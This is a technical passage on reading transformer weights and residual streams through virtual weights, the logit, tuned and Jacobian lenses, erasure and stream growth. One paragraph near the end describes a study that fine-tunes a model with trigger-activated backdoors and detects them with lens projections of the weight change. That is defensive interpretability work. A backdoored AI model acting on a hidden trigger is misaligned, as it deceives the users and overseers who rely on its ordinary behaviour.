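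These responses can be as large as the virtual weight even if none of the vectors are aligned. Suppose all the read and write vectors have length 1 and random directions in 768 dimensions, s is 1, and half of a layer's 3,072 neurons are active. A typical virtual weight then has a size of 0.036. Each product in the sum is about 0.0013, but the sum of all 1,536 products has a typical size of 0.05. Real vectors have other lengths, so this example shows only that many tiny responses can together outweigh one direct connection.

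Attention heads can carry part of the response to later positions in the text, so a full version of J has to track those positions too. The formula also holds only for small changes. For example, if an intervening ReLU neuron reads along e1 with a bias of −0.5, it outputs zero when the early neuron's activation is 0.4 but a positive value when it is 1. The derivative at either point would not predict the effect of changing the early activation from 0.4 to 1.

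### What the tuned lens measured

The idea that layers use different bases owes much to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Before the final normalization and the unembedding, the tuned lens applies a learned affine map, called a translator, to the stream at layer k:

logits = W_U · Norm(A_k x_k + b_k)

The matrix A_k can rotate and stretch the residual stream, and the vector b_k shifts it. If A_k is the identity and b_k is zero, the formula is the logit lens.

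Each layer's translator started as the identity and was trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, while the model stayed unchanged. The training minimized the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the target was the model's own prediction and not the correct next token, training did not reward the translator for finding information that the model does not use.

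The translators fixed a large error in the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. Its average prediction over many texts differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of the study's smallest and largest Pythia models (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token.

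The logit lens's bias doesn't by itself show that the basis changes between layers. If later layers add roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every text, the logit lens leaves that vector out and is wrong in the same way each time. The shift b_k can correct this error without changing the basis. The argument for the matrix A_k rests on a different measurement, representational drift.

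To measure drift, the researchers computed the covariance matrix of the stream at each layer of Pythia 12B, which shows the directions in which the stream varies most from token to token. They compared these matrices across layers using cosine similarity over all entries. Two dimensions with very large variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison at first. With these two removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it.

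They also applied the translator for one layer to the stream at another and measured how much the prediction error rose. This transfer penalty was low overall, especially between nearby layers. It was larger for pairs of layers with less similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and penalty. The translators therefore respond to something that changes gradually with depth, and neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable for the final prediction. The objection needs a stronger result than this, since many virtual weights connect neighbouring layers.

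### Why a good translator doesn't prove that the stream turns

Covariance can change without any re-encoding. Suppose the stream varies along one axis with a variance of 1, and a layer adds unrelated information along a second axis with a variance of 9. The similarity of the covariance matrices before and after is 0.11, although the original information is still on the first axis and every virtual weight along that axis is as accurate as before.

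The success of A_k also doesn't show what the layers do to a vector. In the example with e1 and e2, suppose the unembedding reads only e2. A translator trained before the middle layer would learn to send e1 to e2, because this predicts the output. The translator would be imitating the middle layer's computation, but anyone who took it for a change of coordinates would conclude that e1 itself had turned into e2. This may not matter for predicting total effects, but it means that a translator is closer to an estimate of J than to a change of coordinates.

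A map fitted to ordinary activations isn't necessarily a good estimate of J either. Take a ReLU neuron with a bias of −5 whose input is 0 in 90% of texts and 10 in the rest. Its activation is 0 or 5, so the best straight-line fit has a slope of 0.5. But the neuron's response per unit of a small input change is 0 in 90% of texts and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.1. The fitted map can therefore give wrong predictions of what happens when one changes the activations.

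Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured this gap in transformers the size of GPT-2 small. The best linear prediction of what a layer adds had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the layer's average derivative. The similarity was 0.98 on artificial streams with the same mean and covariance but a normal distribution, where theory predicts that the two agree. So the gap comes mainly from the real distribution not being normal. The maps in this comparison were fitted to single layers, but tuned lens translators are also linear maps fitted to real activations and face the same problem.

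### How much the encoding changes from layer to layer

The same paper offers some of the best evidence for turning. Oskin trained 12-layer models with a 768-dimensional stream and tracked the directions that represent concepts. From one layer to the next, these directions turned together by about 29 degrees. A single rotation, fitted to about 250,000 stream vectors and never to the concept directions, predicted their new positions with an R² of 0.93. Assuming that the directions hadn't moved gave an R² of 0.76. The turn is therefore real and much the same for all texts, but predictions across a single layer are still fairly good without it.

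A layer that only adds to the residual stream can still rotate directions in it. If the layer adds roughly a fixed linear function of the stream, D x, the result is roughly (I + D) x, and the matrix I + D can contain a rotation. For example, adding e2 − e1 to e1 gives e2, which is e1 turned by 90 degrees.

The size of the turn depends on what the rotation is fitted to, even within the same architecture. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin reports that the whole stream turns by only 10 to 18 degrees per layer, except for 81 degrees between layers 0 and 1. But each layer's average MLP input for each vocabulary token turns by a median of 56 degrees per layer.

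Much of what a layer adds does follow a fixed rule. Oskin fitted one linear map per layer, which accounted for 74% of the layer's additions on new text. This figure is the square root of a share of squared length, so the share of variance would be about 55%. When the map's output replaced a layer's real output at the position being predicted, the model's top token stayed the same in a median of 92% of cases. This supports William_S's suspicion that the stream goes through something like a linear transformation. However, the map was fitted to ordinary streams, so it may not describe how a layer responds to one neuron's write vector.

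Oskin concludes that the model writes its final answer afresh in the late layers rather than rotating accumulated content toward the unembedding. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change in the stream, and 64% of the resulting state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state contained. The evidence for both the rotation and the late writing comes mainly from one author's models, all of them small even by 2019 standards.

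In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a tuned lens on 226 million tokens for each of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then took the directions that each layer's translator corrects most strongly and measured how similar these were in consecutive layers. In all eight models, the similarity rises, stays fairly level and then falls. On average, the rising phase covers about 20% of the layers, the level phase 59% and the falling phase 21%.

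In the middle phase, the tuned lens came to rank the model's final token first at about 56% of positions, while the logit lens did so at only 3% to 10%. In the late phase, the logit lens reached 30% to 50%. So for most of the model's depth, information about the coming prediction is present in a form that the unembedding can't decode, and this form changes most near the first and last layers. The middle phase grows in proportion to the model's depth, while the early and late phases span a nearly constant number of layers, so even widely separated middle layers in a deep model may store predictions in a similar way.

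That inference is tentative. The measure tracks which directions the translators correct, so it has the translators' limits, and it could miss turning within a stable set of directions. Lombardo and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also found that what a layer adds is nearly perpendicular to the stream at every depth. This finding doesn't show whether layers turn the stream or write new information, because turning a vector slightly also means adding something nearly perpendicular to it.

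### Following one vector through the model

A more direct test is to write a known vector into the stream and look for it later. Oskin did this at 10% of the positions in a text, using vectors with a tenth of the stream's typical norm at that depth. The vectors were random directions, the layer's average directions for tokens, the stream's main directions of variation, or rows of W_U. At the end of the model, the difference between the altered and unaltered streams is the written vector plus the changes it caused in the outputs of later layers.

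If no layer responded, the difference would have a cosine of 1 with the written vector. The cosine was 0.11 for vectors written before layer 2. For those written just before the last layer, layer 11, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, depending on the kind of vector. A cosine of 0.11 could mean that later layers removed most of the written vector, or that they left it at full strength and added perpendicular responses that made the whole difference nine times as long as the vector.

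At every depth, random directions changed least and the stream's main directions of variation usually changed most, which makes sense if the model has components that act on those main directions. This is a problem for reading weights, because a trained neuron presumably writes along directions that other components use.

The experiment also measured how quickly the responses build up. For a vector written before layer 3, the cosine between that vector and the resulting difference was 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. The original vector therefore made up about 79% of the difference's squared length after one layer, but only 6% after nine. This is the change from r · w to r · Jw in a running model. The virtual weight describes most of what a component could read one layer later, but after nine layers nearly all of the difference comes from the responses.

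Multiplying the written vector by a series of fitted rotations did not help much. After three layers, the rotated vector had a cosine of 0.60 with the observed difference, lower than the original vector's. Once Oskin removed the component along the original vector, the rotation explained only another 0.065 to 0.11. None of the fitted maps predicted the direction of the remaining response. So the stream in this model does not simply carry each vector along and rotate it, even though the model's concept directions do rotate on average.

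Vocabulary projections are least reliable for early writes. When a vector copied a token's row of W_U, Oskin measured what share of the length of the difference it made to the model's final state lay in the 64 directions along which those rows vary most. The share was 0.27 for early writes and 0.43 for late ones, compared with 0.29 expected by chance. A neuron near the bottom of this model could therefore write exactly the unembedding vector of *coffee*, and the final difference would be no more related to the vocabulary than if it had written a random vector.

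Later layers can also weaken a direct effect on the logits. Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct effects on a predicted token at that position, then ran the model again. The token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct effects. Oskin attributes this to self-repair, in which the remaining components change what they compute once the others are gone. Normalization could explain part of it, since removing components also shortens the final stream and so enlarges every logit.

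### Erasure

The clearest case of removal comes from a small model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear out information that the model no longer needs, which would free up space in the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a set of attention heads that do this. They measured how much of a component's output b remained in a later stream a with the ratio

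(a · b) / (b · b)

This is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. Unlike a cosine, it doesn't fall when other layers add perpendicular vectors, so it distinguishes removing b from diluting it.

One head in layer 0 had a ratio of about 1 from the moment it wrote until the end of layer 1. The median ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled a median of 90.7% of the layer 0 head's output.

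The six heads could have written in the opposite direction to the early head by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from what the six heads copy, but left it in the residual stream. The six heads then mostly stopped writing in the opposite direction, and the ratio after layer 2 stayed at 0.91. They were therefore reading the early head's output and writing back a negative version of it, much as the depletion neurons described earlier are arranged to do.

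A virtual weight between the early head and a component in layer 1 is still a good guide to what that component receives, but one between the early head and a component in layer 3 is nearly irrelevant, though numerically correct. The erasure would show up in the series for r · Jw, because for each vector w that the early head writes, the six heads' response D w is close to −w and cancels the direct term.

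The same problem affects projections onto the vocabulary. Janiak and colleagues measured the early head's direct effect on the difference between the model's top two predictions, and did the same for the part of the six later heads' output that responds to the early head. The two effects had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the later heads removed about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution, so the early head's direct effect alone is misleadingly large.

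They also wrote prompts on which the direct effect looked convincing. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts *bottom*, and the early head's output favours *bottom* over *top*. But the head's direct effect stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it can't be using the cupboard sentence to predict the word. Four other heads with large direct effects lost most of them in the same test.

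It isn't clear why the model writes this vector and then deletes it. Perhaps components in layers 0 and 1 use it, but the experiments didn't test this. The paper covers one head in one small model and doesn't show how much of a large model's early output is later erased. The falling cosines at nine layers' distance in the later work could come from erasure, dilution or both, and applying this ratio to the same vectors would be an easy way to find out.

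### A stream that grows

A written vector can also lose influence without any component removing it, because normalization reduces the effect of a fixed-length vector as the residual stream grows. In Oskin's models, the stream's length grew by a factor of 1.59 from layer 1 to layer 6 and 1.74 from layer 8 to layer 11. Growth over these two stretches alone reduces an early vector's influence to about 36% of what it was. The effect could be much stronger in a deeper model. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, a vector would keep only about 14% of its influence after 40 layers.

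Lombardo and colleagues found that the vector each layer adds also gets longer with depth in the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, rising sharply, by up to ten times, in the late phase. Components near the output therefore add their vectors to much weaker signals from the early layers.

Growth of the residual stream weakens an early signal but doesn't change its encoding. If the last layers depend on that signal, the layers in between have to strengthen it, which may be one use of enrichment neurons.

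### Why the middle layers avoid the output's encoding

Vocabulary projections would be easier to interpret if every layer stored information in the form that the unembedding decodes. Oskin proposes that models don't do this because attention heads average vectors from different positions. If those vectors contained next-word predictions, averaging would mix the predictions of one position with those of others. Storing the information along directions that don't affect the unembedding's output would avoid this.

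To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention heads copy by 10 degrees toward the unembedding's directions. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging it with others, the ratio fell to 1.05. So the damage comes from the averaging, which is consistent with the explanation. The ratio was only 16 for rotations of 40 degrees, but rotations that large harm the model in any direction.

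MLPs don't average across positions, but until the last four layers they also write at roughly 85 degrees to the final prediction. Oskin suggests this is because the information they read and add to is already stored that way. This is plausible, though the rotation experiment tested only attention.

Oskin trained models to share one encoding across layers by adding a penalty that pushed every layer's stream, as seen through the unembedding, toward the final prediction. The six usable models trained this way predicted text almost as well as ordinary ones, but their direct effects were almost impossible to interpret. The MLPs together raised the predicted token's logit by an average of 9,103, compared with 255 in ordinary models, and the attention heads lowered it by 8,113. The sensible final prediction came from what remained after this cancellation and the final normalization. A shared encoding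 therefore doesn't guarantee that a component's direct effect is close to its total effect.

### How far the layers share a basis

Several results suggest that virtual weights remain usable. Oskin estimated how many dimensions the stream mainly uses at each depth, excluding a few coordinates with extreme variance. Among layers 8 to 11, the largest estimate for a single layer was about 175 of 768 dimensions, and the estimate for all four layers combined was 183. The combined figure would have been several hundred if each layer had used its own part of the stream, so the layers share one working space. This doesn't prove that a given direction keeps its meaning, because directions could rotate within that space.

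A stronger test used read vectors from the trained model. Oskin took 12 neurons in a late layer that each promote one clear token, wrote each neuron's read vector into the stream two layers earlier, and measured how much the token rose in the model's ranking. On average, 86% of the rise disappeared when the neuron could no longer write its output, so most of the effect went through that neuron. In one case, the neuron's activation rose by 24 standard deviations, and its token, *around*, went from rank 1,116 to rank 32. When Oskin estimated the direction from the neuron's activations instead of taking it from the weights, only 55% of the effect passed through the neuron.

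This would be hard to explain if layers 8 and 10 had unrelated bases, but it is a best case. The written vector pointed exactly along the read vector, the gap was only two layers, and neither layer was near the start or end of the model. For an ordinary pair of neurons, the cosine between the write and read vectors is small, so the same amount of interference from the layers in between could easily exceed the direct connection.

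A virtual weight can reveal effects that a vocabulary projection misses. In another experiment, Oskin wrote a vector at layer 8 and added a neuron at layer 10 that detects it and promotes an unrelated token. The vector alone raised the token's ranking by a factor of 1.1, and the neuron alone left it unchanged, but together they raised it by a factor of 3.5. The effect was largest when the written vector was a random direction, which has no meaningful projection onto the vocabulary. But to make the neuron work, Oskin measured what arrived at layer 10 and used that as its read vector, because the written vector arrives mixed with the model's responses to it.

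The objection to comparing weights across layers is therefore too strong for neighbouring layers and roughly right for distant ones. In these 12-layer models, a virtual weight across one to three layers describes a large part of what arrives, except in the first layer or two, which re-encode the input token. Across nine layers, it describes a small part, and the responses of the layers in between can give the total effect the opposite sign. The limits are probably different in a model with 60 or more layers, where each layer may change the stream less. None of these studies compares r · w with r · Jw for a large sample of neuron pairs. That comparison would show how quickly the virtual weight stops predicting the total effect as the layers get further apart, and the derivatives it needs are easy to compute in a small model.

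## Correcting weight readings for changes between layers

William_S, who objected to comparing weights across layers, also suggested passing the weights through the tuned lens's translators before comparing them. Researchers have since proposed other maps. With any of these maps, the corrected reading replaces a write vector w with Mw, where the matrix M estimates what w has become by the time the unembedding or a later neuron reads it.

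### Translating the weights

William_S gave no formulas, so the ones here are derivations from the tuned lens's definition, not published results. The translator for layer l turns the stream x into A_l x + b_l. If a neuron adds w to the stream, the translated stream changes by A_l w, because b_l is the same with and without the neuron. Multiplying by the unembedding gives the corrected vocabulary projection:

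W_U A_l w

In the toy model from earlier, the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for *cat*, (0.8, 0.6) for *dog* and (−0.6, 0.8) for *tax*, and w = (2, 1). The plain projection ranks *dog* first with 2.2 and *tax* last with −0.4. If the translator rotates the stream by 90 degrees, so that A_l w = (−1, 2), the corrected scores are −1 for *cat*, 0.4 for *dog* and 2.2 for *tax*, which now ranks first.

For a virtual weight between a neuron in layer l and one in layer m, assume that both translators carry the same information to the same final vector. A vector δ at layer m then matches w at layer l if A_m δ = A_l w. Solving for δ and taking the dot product with the read vector r gives

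r · A_m⁻¹ A_l w

If the two layers have the same translator, the matrices cancel and leave the ordinary virtual weight r · w. A read vector must be translated with the inverse transpose, as (A_m⁻¹)ᵀ r, so that it has the same dot product with the translated stream as r has with the original one. Multiplying both r and w by their translators would be a mistake. For example, if both translators doubled every vector, the virtual weight would become four times as large, although nothing changes between the layers.

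The same rule gives a list of the predictions that a neuron responds to, W_U (A_m⁻¹)ᵀ r. It doesn't give the input tokens, because the translators are fitted only to next-token predictions. William_S therefore suggested training a second set of maps that recover the current token from each layer's stream. It might be easier to fit maps in the other direction, from the token to the stream. If C_m turns a token's embedding into the best estimate of the stream at layer m, the corrected input list is W_E C_mᵀ r, which needs no inverse. The effective embedding is similar, but uses the model's own first MLP instead of a fitted map.

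### What the translators don't learn

A translator that predicts the output well can still correct virtual weights badly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a middle layer turns e1 into e2 and leaves e2 alone. If the unembedding reads only e2, a translator applied before that layer has to send e1 to something the unembedding reads as e2. The translator starts as the identity, and training doesn't change the part of its output that the unembedding ignores, so it ends up sending e1 to e1 + e2 instead of e2.

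This correction gives the right vocabulary projection for a neuron that writes e1. But the neuron's corrected virtual weights with the later neurons that read e1 and e2 are both 1, while the true totals are 0 and 1, respectively. The correction includes the connection to the e2 reader, which the plain virtual weight leaves out, but it also keeps the connection to the e1 reader, which the middle layer cancels.

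Real translators probably stay close to the identity along many directions. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the tuned lens's code also pulls the translators toward the identity during training. If a neuron writes position information that only a later attention head uses, the translators may return its write vector almost unchanged, whatever the layers in between do to it.

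Inverting a translator can cause larger errors. If the unembedding in the example reads both e1 and e2, the translator before the middle layer learns to send both to e2. It then has no inverse, because e2 could have come from either vector. One can still correct virtual weights that start at this layer, but not those that lead to it. A translator that shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length has an inverse, but the inverse multiplies errors along that direction by 100. An error of 0.01 in A_l w then becomes an error of 1, as large as the largest possible virtual weight between two unit vectors.

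The assumption that both translators produce the same final vector is also only roughly true, because attention heads between the two layers add information that the earlier stream lacked. With less information, the earlier translator makes less confident predictions, so it tends to shrink the vectors it translates. A small corrected virtual weight may therefore mean only that the early stream predicts the output poorly.

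### Causal tests of the tuned lens

The strongest evidence for the translators is that directions that influence the tuned lens's predictions also influence the model's. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tests this with causal basis extraction. To measure a direction's influence, the researchers replaced the stream's component along it with that component's average, then used KL divergence to calculate how much the lens's predictions changed. They searched for the most influential direction, then the most influential one perpendicular to it, and so on. Then they made the same replacements in the model.

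At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the influence of directions on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. The match was weaker for the least influential directions, which still changed the model's predictions by at least 0.002 bits. The model is therefore somewhat more sensitive than the lens, as one would expect if later layers use information that the translator ignores.

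The second test measured whether the lens's predictions and the model's change in the same way when the stream is altered. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the stream's content along them with content from another, randomly chosen text, one position at a time. They compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities, using a cosine similarity that gives more weight to likely tokens. This similarity, which they call stimulus-response alignment, was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. But each lens was tested on its own ten directions, which could explain some of the difference.

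This second test is close to the one needed to check the corrected projection W_U A_l w, because it compares predicted changes with real ones. However, it changes ten directions at once, all chosen for their influence on the lens, and a neuron's write vector may point mostly along other directions. Neither test involves A_m⁻¹, so neither directly supports the corrected virtual weights.

### One autoencoder for every layer

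Lawson and colleagues used the translators together with their inverses. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the streams from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. If layers share an encoding, a feature that becomes active at one layer should stay active at later ones.

For any single token, a feature was mostly active at only one layer, but that layer could differ between tokens. The variance in a typical feature's active layer was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, depending on the model. Only about 1% to 10% of a feature's own variance occurred within a single token.

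Changing coordinates could explain this, because a feature tied to one direction would stop detecting information that moves to another. So Lawson and colleagues trained new autoencoders, applying each layer's translator to its stream vectors before encoding and the translator's inverse to the output. They expected features to stay active across more layers. On single tokens, activity did spread across slightly more layers. Across all tokens, however, the 54% to 88% fell to between 37% and 41%, meaning each feature was tied to a narrower range of layers than before.

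The table gives the share of variance the autoencoder failed to reproduce and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original residual stream.

| Pythia model | Variance missed, plain | Variance missed, with translators | Rise in loss, plain | Rise in loss, with translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| 160 million parameters | 10.6% | 8.8% | 0.432 | −0.080 |
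| 410 million parameters | 8.1% | 7.3% | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The lower figures for missed variance mean little, because Lawson and colleagues measured them on the translated vectors. A translator could lower them just by shrinking whatever is hard to reconstruct. The loss is a fairer measure. It improved in the two smaller models, but its rise doubled in the largest. Errors enlarged by the inverse could explain why the largest model did worse even though its autoencoder missed less variance, but nobody has checked. Oddly, replacing the stream with an imperfect copy slightly improved the middle model's predictions.

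In these experiments, features carried over from layer to layer much less than we'd expect if the translators put every layer into one shared encoding. The experiments don't test virtual weights, though.

### Fitting a map from layer to layer

One can avoid inverting a translator by fitting a map directly from one layer's stream to another's. The tuned lens paper mentions that Din and colleagues proposed a method similar to its own at the same time, in 2023. For virtual weights, the natural choice is ordinary linear regression, which finds the matrix M and shift c that minimize the average squared distance between x_m and M x_l + c. The solution is

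M = Cov(x_m, x_l) Cov(x_l)⁻¹

and the corrected virtual weight is r · Mw. This map doesn't depend on the unembedding, so it also covers information that later neurons read but that never affects the predicted token. It still involves an inverse, so it is unreliable along directions in which the stream hardly varies.

A more serious problem is that regression can pick up a correlation where there is no causal effect. Suppose an attention head copies information about California from the token *Los* to the next token. That token is usually *Angeles*, so in the regression the early stream's direction for *Angeles* predicts the later stream's direction for California. If a neuron writes the *Angeles* direction at a token that doesn't follow *Los*, the head has nothing to copy, and the regression predicts an effect that doesn't happen.

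The translators have the same weakness. Oskin's comparison, described earlier, also showed that a layer's best linear fit can differ a lot from its average derivative.

### The Jacobian lens

The average derivative is itself a candidate for the map. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is built on it. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, like the D_k of the previous section. The J-lens uses the average

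J_l = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_l,t

over positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. Here x_l,t is the stream at layer l and position t. To read a stream vector, one computes W_U · Norm(J_l x) and sorts the tokens by score. Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens.

For a single text, the effect at the same position is the product (I + D) (I + D) … from the previous section, so the J-lens averages the total-effect expansion itself. It needs no training objective and no inverse. The corrected vocabulary projection is W_U J_l w. For virtual weights, one needs the average Jacobian from layer l to layer m instead of to the final layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines the lens in this more general way, with any layer as the target. If J_lm is that average, the corrected virtual weight is

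r · J_lm w

which is the average total effect of a small write on the later neuron's input. In the *Los Angeles* example, this map would credit the *Angeles* direction only with what the model computes from it, and not with what the head copies from *Los*.

The Anthropic researchers compared the three lenses on six prompts chosen to illustrate their differences. They number layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. On a multi-step question, the J-lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* as the top token in successive layers. The logit lens also gave *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but only fragments such as *vah* and *valea* below layer 58. The tuned lens gave the final answer from early on and missed the intermediate steps, which is what its training rewards. All three lenses agreed in the last few layers.

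The J-lens doesn't fully solve even the problem of reading the stream. In about the first third of the model, its lists are mostly noise, and the researchers can't say whether this comes from the model itself or from a failure of the lens. They found the logit lens quite useful in practice, though less reliable than the J-lens.

### What an average can hide

An average derivative can be zero even if a neuron has a large effect on every text. If its write raises a later neuron's input by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is 0. This is likely with gated neurons, because the derivative of a gated neuron's activation with respect to its gate input is the slope of Swish times r_in · x̂, so it changes sign whenever r_in · x̂ does. An earlier neuron that opens the gate could strongly affect the stream in every text, but in opposite directions that cancel in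 the average.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, separate this loss from the size of the effect. For a vector v of length 1, they show that

length of J v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average length of the response to v. The factor ρ_τ measures how closely the directions of the responses agree across later positions, and ρ_c measures how closely they agree across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the average response has length 2, ρ_τ is 0.5 and ρ_c is 0.1, the lens gives a vector of length only 0.1. So a short J w doesn't mean that a neuron has little effect.

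They also reject a proposal to treat the J-lens as approximately a regression map. The proposal assumes that the stream is normally distributed, but real streams have a few dimensions with extreme values.

Averages can also include a lot of noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the derivatives are large for only a few pairs of positions. It proposes computing the lens from those pairs alone and treating the rest as noise.

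Keeping a separate map for each text would avoid averaging altogether. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) takes this approach furthest, with a linear map that reproduces the model's output on one input. But such a map describes only that input, so it isn't much use for learning what a neuron does in general.

### Does the correction improve the token lists?

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested the J-lens by writing vectors into the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. It compared each word's row of W_U with the word's J-lens direction, which is that row multiplied by J_lᵀ. The average cosine between the two was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. The plain and corrected projections therefore compare a neuron's write vector with very different directions for most of the model's depth.

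W_U J_l w can mispredict effects at the last token of a prompt. If it predicted them correctly, the J-lens direction would raise a word's score more than any other vector of the same length. Zahedi and colleagues found that adding the plain unembedding direction made the chosen word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward, whereas the J-lens direction did not reach that rate until layers 22 to 30.

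This is evidence against correcting every projection, but the added vectors were as long as the residual stream vector, and derivatives describe the effects of small changes. A vector that long may outweigh whatever the later layers do. A single neuron usually writes a vector closer in length to Oskin's, which were much shorter and lost their link to the vocabulary when written in early layers. The J-lens also averages over effects on later positions, and the last token has no later positions.

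The J-lens direction did better than the unembedding direction when later tokens had to use the information. Zahedi and colleagues took prompts that ask for a country's capital and, at the token naming the country, replaced that country's direction with another's. With J-lens directions at layer 20, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for unembedding directions. For companies and their products, at layer 21, the rates were 45% and 16%.

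Both kinds of direction failed on antonyms and translations, succeeding at most 7% of the time. Copying the whole stream vector from a prompt with the new word worked 80% to 88% of the time, so the stream did contain the information. The J-lens ranked words with many dictionary senses worse than words with few. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, because a word like *flat* has no consistent effect until the context settles its meaning. A neuron that writes such a word could have a poor corrected list for the same reason.

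The Anthropic paper also compares J-lens directions with neurons' write vectors. The researchers fed single directions of length 1 into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The write vectors of neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs about as long as random directions did at every depth, so the typical neuron doesn't write along the directions that later layers respond to most. But an MLP's response depends on everything else in the residual stream, so feeding it one direction at a time gives only a rough idea of how it treats a neuron's output.

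*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for sparse autoencoder features. The features with the most peaked J-lens lists were amplified most, and the half with the least peaked lists were near the random level. Directions the J-lens picks out also connect more strongly, and to more neurons, than other directions. The kurtosis of the corrected list might therefore help find features whose output many later neurons use.

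Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, come closest to testing corrected projections of weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They then subtracted the original weights from the new ones and used SVD to find the main directions that the difference writes into the residual stream. They projected these directions onto the vocabulary and checked how highly a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

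The methods tried were the plain projection, the J-lens, and a refinement called the J++-lens. The J++-lens sorts stream vectors into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each, and combines the eight resulting matrices with weights fitted on questions whose intermediate steps are known. It also changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the layers, to reduce noise.

Within single layers, the J-lens gave the word a better median rank than the plain projection in 10 of 12 settings. Combining all layers rarely improved the rank, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens beat the plain projection in all 12 settings and the J-lens in 11. It ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 settings. Correcting a weight projection can therefore help, at least with a carefully filtered average. However, these tests used the main directions of a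 change to whole matrices, and a single neuron's write vector may be harder to read.

### Virtual weights remain untested

No published experiment appears to have checked whether correcting the virtual weights between individual neurons makes them predict behaviour better. The 2023 proposal therefore seems untested for half of what it was meant to fix.

The experiment would take little compute. Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass through the model per dimension of the stream, or 768 per text for GPT-2 small. But for a single later neuron, one backward pass from r · x_m gives its derivative with respect to the stream at every earlier layer. Dot products of these derivatives with the write vectors then cover all earlier neurons. One could compare these averages, the translated weights and the plain virtual weights with how removing an earlier neuron's output changes the later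 neuron's input on new text.

Such a comparison should separate the correction from the direct connection:

r · J_lm w = r · w + r · (J_lm − I) w

Unless the identity part of the map is subtracted, it can make the map look better than it is. The model card for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that the lens of a randomly initialized model had a similarity of 0.509 to that of the fully trained one, but only 0.008 after subtracting the identity part. The rest of the map may be too small to matter between neighbouring layers. It should matter most between distant layers, but the effects there also vary more with context, so an average may predict them poorly.

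All of these corrections also depend on data, so they lose an advantage that made weights attractive. Each translator was trained on about 66 million tokens, and the J-lens averages over its 1,000 prompts. If a neuron between the two layers responds only to Hungarian legal prose and the sample contains none, its derivative stays close to zero, and the map omits anything the neuron would erase or re-encode. The dependence is weaker than with scores such as ERA and TWERA, which need both features to be active in the sample. Once estimated, a map applies to every neuron in the layer, even those that were never active in the sample, but it only describes what would happen to their output in contexts like the sampled ones.
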